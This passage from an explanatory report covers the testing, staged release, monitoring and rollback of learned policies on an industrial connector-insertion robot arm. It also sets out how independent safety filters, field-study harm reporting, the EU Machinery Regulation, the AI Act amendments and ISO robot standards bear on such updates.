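| Release to a few robots first | Problems that appear only in normal work | Rare harm, and conditions on the other robots |
| Monitoring | Decline caused by wear, new parts or changes in the work | Damage that no sensor or person notices |
| Rollback | Continued use of a version that has proved bad | Harm that has already happened |
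| Separately verified safety filter | Dangerous commands from any version | Hazards outside its rules or its sensors' view |

For the connector arm, the fixed test set should include old connectors, the latest batch, a tilted plug, a plug resting on the rim and a dummy hand near the socket. The engineer has to keep the test attempts out of the training data, because otherwise the policy could learn the test cases without improving elsewhere.

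Each case needs enough attempts, because a good overall average can hide the loss of one skill. For a single case, 59 attempts without a failure are enough to support a 95% success rate, but a version that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing this test. Allowing up to three failures in 153 attempts gives equally strong evidence, and the same version passes 93% of the time. Testing ten cases this way takes about 13 hours, which an arm with a programmed reset can manage overnight. The engineer should set a separate limit on force in these tests, because a successful insertion can still strain the board.

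Before the new version controls a robot arm at work, it can run in the background while the old version acts. The engineer can compare the actions the two versions propose and look for large differences, especially near people's hands. This test is easy and safe to run, but it cannot show what would happen in states that only the new version would reach.

A limited release reduces the damage from a fault that the tests missed. Suppose a new version breaks a board once in 1,000 attempts, and the factory has 20 arms that each make 960 attempts per shift. If all 20 arms get the new version, they break about 19 boards in the first shift. If only two arms get it, they break about two boards and still have an 85% chance of revealing the fault during that shift. A fault that broke boards one-tenth as often would probably go unseen on two arms for several shifts.

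The engineer should choose an alarm threshold before monitoring begins, because people can explain away almost any run of failures. If the arm normally succeeds in 95% of attempts, the engineer might set an alarm for ten or more failures in a block of 100. This alarm would sound by chance in about 3% of blocks, and it would catch a fall to 85% success within one block 94% of the time. Harm is too rare to monitor this way, so the engineer should also track peak forces, overrides by the filter and the smallest distance between the arm and a hand, which can change long before anyone is hurt.

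A rollback has to restore everything that affected the old version's behaviour, including the filter settings and camera calibration. The switch should happen between attempts, with the arm at rest. The engineer also has to set aside the data that the bad version collected until someone has checked the labels, because if half-seated plugs were labelled as successes, the next round of training could bring the same fault back. If the factory has changed connectors since the old version last ran, that version may no longer be safe, in which case the arm should stop.

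The filter needs its own release process. The training program should not have permission to change the filter's code, its settings or the limits close to the motors, and the controller should not start if any of these differs from the verified version. The engineer has to verify the filter again whenever the robot gets a new camera or its stopping distance changes.

A filter that learns doesn't provide this independence. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to correct the actions of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. It achieved a 99.95% safety rate on a task of walking while avoiding a protected region. When a strong push made a fall unavoidable, the robot learned to fall away from that region. These results are useful, particularly for cases where no safe action exists, but they carry no formal guarantee. Retraining such a network changes the protection itself,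 so every new version needs its own safety evidence.

### How field studies report harm

Research papers could help an engineer estimate how much harm to expect, but many report success in detail and harm only indirectly.

| Study | What it counted | What the count leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Collisions with obstacles during training | Risk to people, since nobody was in the robot's path |
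| Wendl and colleagues | Cost against a safety budget in every training run | How the cost relates to injury or repairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Largest violation of the motion limits in periodic tests | Violations between the tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Failed attempts | How often a failure caused harm |
| Gu and colleagues | Progress, completed tasks and takeover rate | How many trials ended in a safety stop |
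| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Task success and equipment faults | How many failures damaged an object or nearly hurt someone |

The first three studies aimed to make exploration safe, so they measured violations. The other three aimed mainly to improve performance, and their main measures don't include rates of damage or near misses. Gu and colleagues score a safety stop the same way as a timeout or an ordinary failure, crediting the robot with the stages it had already completed. This is reasonable for measuring progress, but a robot that stops harmlessly and one that nearly hits someone can receive the same score.

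The robots in the fleet study made 9,834 attempts in one day. If people had checked every attempt for damage and found none, the result would have supported a damage rate below about 1 in 3,300 attempts. But this estimate would have applied to the mix of policy versions that ran that day, not to the final checkpoint alone.

A useful safety report gives the number of attempts, the hours during which people were within the robot's reach, and separate counts of injuries, damage, emergency stops and near misses. It also includes a definition of a near miss that was chosen before data collection, such as any moment when the gripper moved faster than a set low speed within 30 cm of a hand. If a count is zero, readers need to know that someone checked for those events.

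### How EU law treats learning machines

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

Whether the Regulation's strictest procedure applies depends on whether machine learning performs a safety function. Article 3(4) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. So slowing the arm near a hand is a safety function, but inserting the plug isn't, as long as nobody relies on the insertion policy for protection. If the engineer relaxed the filter because the policy had learned to avoid hands, the engineer would be relying on the policy for protection, and its legal position could change.

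A manufacturer must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body, for six categories of product in Part A of Annex I. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. One is for separate safety components and the other for machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) that the notified body assess only the learning system, not the whole machine. If a machine falls outside Annex I altogether, Article 25(4) lets the manufacturer carry out the assessment.

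A task policy that learns still has to meet the requirements in Annex III. Under Section 1.2.1, control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying degrees of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. The section prohibits changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, explicitly including during a learning phase. This is a strong legal reason to prevent the training program from changing the filter's limits.

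The law also requires manufacturers to enable a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions and keep those records available for one year. Section 1.3.7 requires designers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine, as well as the risk of contact. An arm that moves differently after an update could startle the worker beside it, so the worker should know when a new version starts.

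### What counts as self-evolving

Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek interprets the term broadly enough to include a neural network that stopped learning before the machine went on sale. On that reading, even a frozen learned filter would need a notified body. This is the view of one company that sells testing services, not an official interpretation. A narrower reading, which fits the phrase better, would include only systems that continue to change in use.

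Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status report from November 2026, states that the European Commission had published four provisional chapters of its guide, but that the editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions. Industry associations had asked that third-party assessment of these systems not become compulsory until at least 24 months after that guidance is final. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, and the July 2026 amendments do not include it.

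For the connector arm, using a conventional filter for protection and letting only the task policy learn is the safest design for compliance and the easiest to test. A manufacturer that wants a learned filter should plan for assessment by a notified body, even if the filter's network is frozen.

### Updates after the machine is in use

A new checkpoint does not always count as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Retraining an insertion policy under an unchanged filter would therefore usually fall outside the definition, but giving the arm a longer reach or a higher speed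 might fall within it.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains rules for high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The connector arm would have this kind of feedback loop if its classifier accepted half-seated plugs and the policy was then trained on them. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

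Neither article now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 generally apply. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (which includes Article 15) and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. Article 43 is not among these provisions, so manufacturers cannot assume that its rule on predetermined changes will carry over. They have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own wording about changes they foresaw or planned.

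| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to products under its Annex I, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The amendments also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Optimising performance or automating a task does not by itself give a system a protective purpose. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, even if protection isn't its purpose. A manufacturer that claims its task policy is not a safety component therefore needs evidence that the independent filter and motor limits will keep the policy's failures from endangering people or property. It should also document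 which parts of the policy may change, within what limits, and which tests each update must pass.

### ISO robot standards

In the current version of ISO 10218, from 2025, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the space shared with people. A new gripper or a sharper connector can therefore require a new risk assessment even if the robot and its policy stay the same.

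ISO standards are voluntary. Under EU law, a manufacturer that follows a standard can presume compliance with the requirements it covers only after the Commission has cited the European version as a harmonised standard. As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet made its first such decision under the Machinery Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026).

A related standard, ISO 13849-1, shows why engineers prefer conventional safety controls. It rates the safety-related parts of a control system by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, means a probability below one in a million per hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one arm. Engineers instead calculate the probability from component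 failure rates, redundancy and how reliably the system detects its own faults. No comparable failure data exist for the weights of a newly updated neural network.
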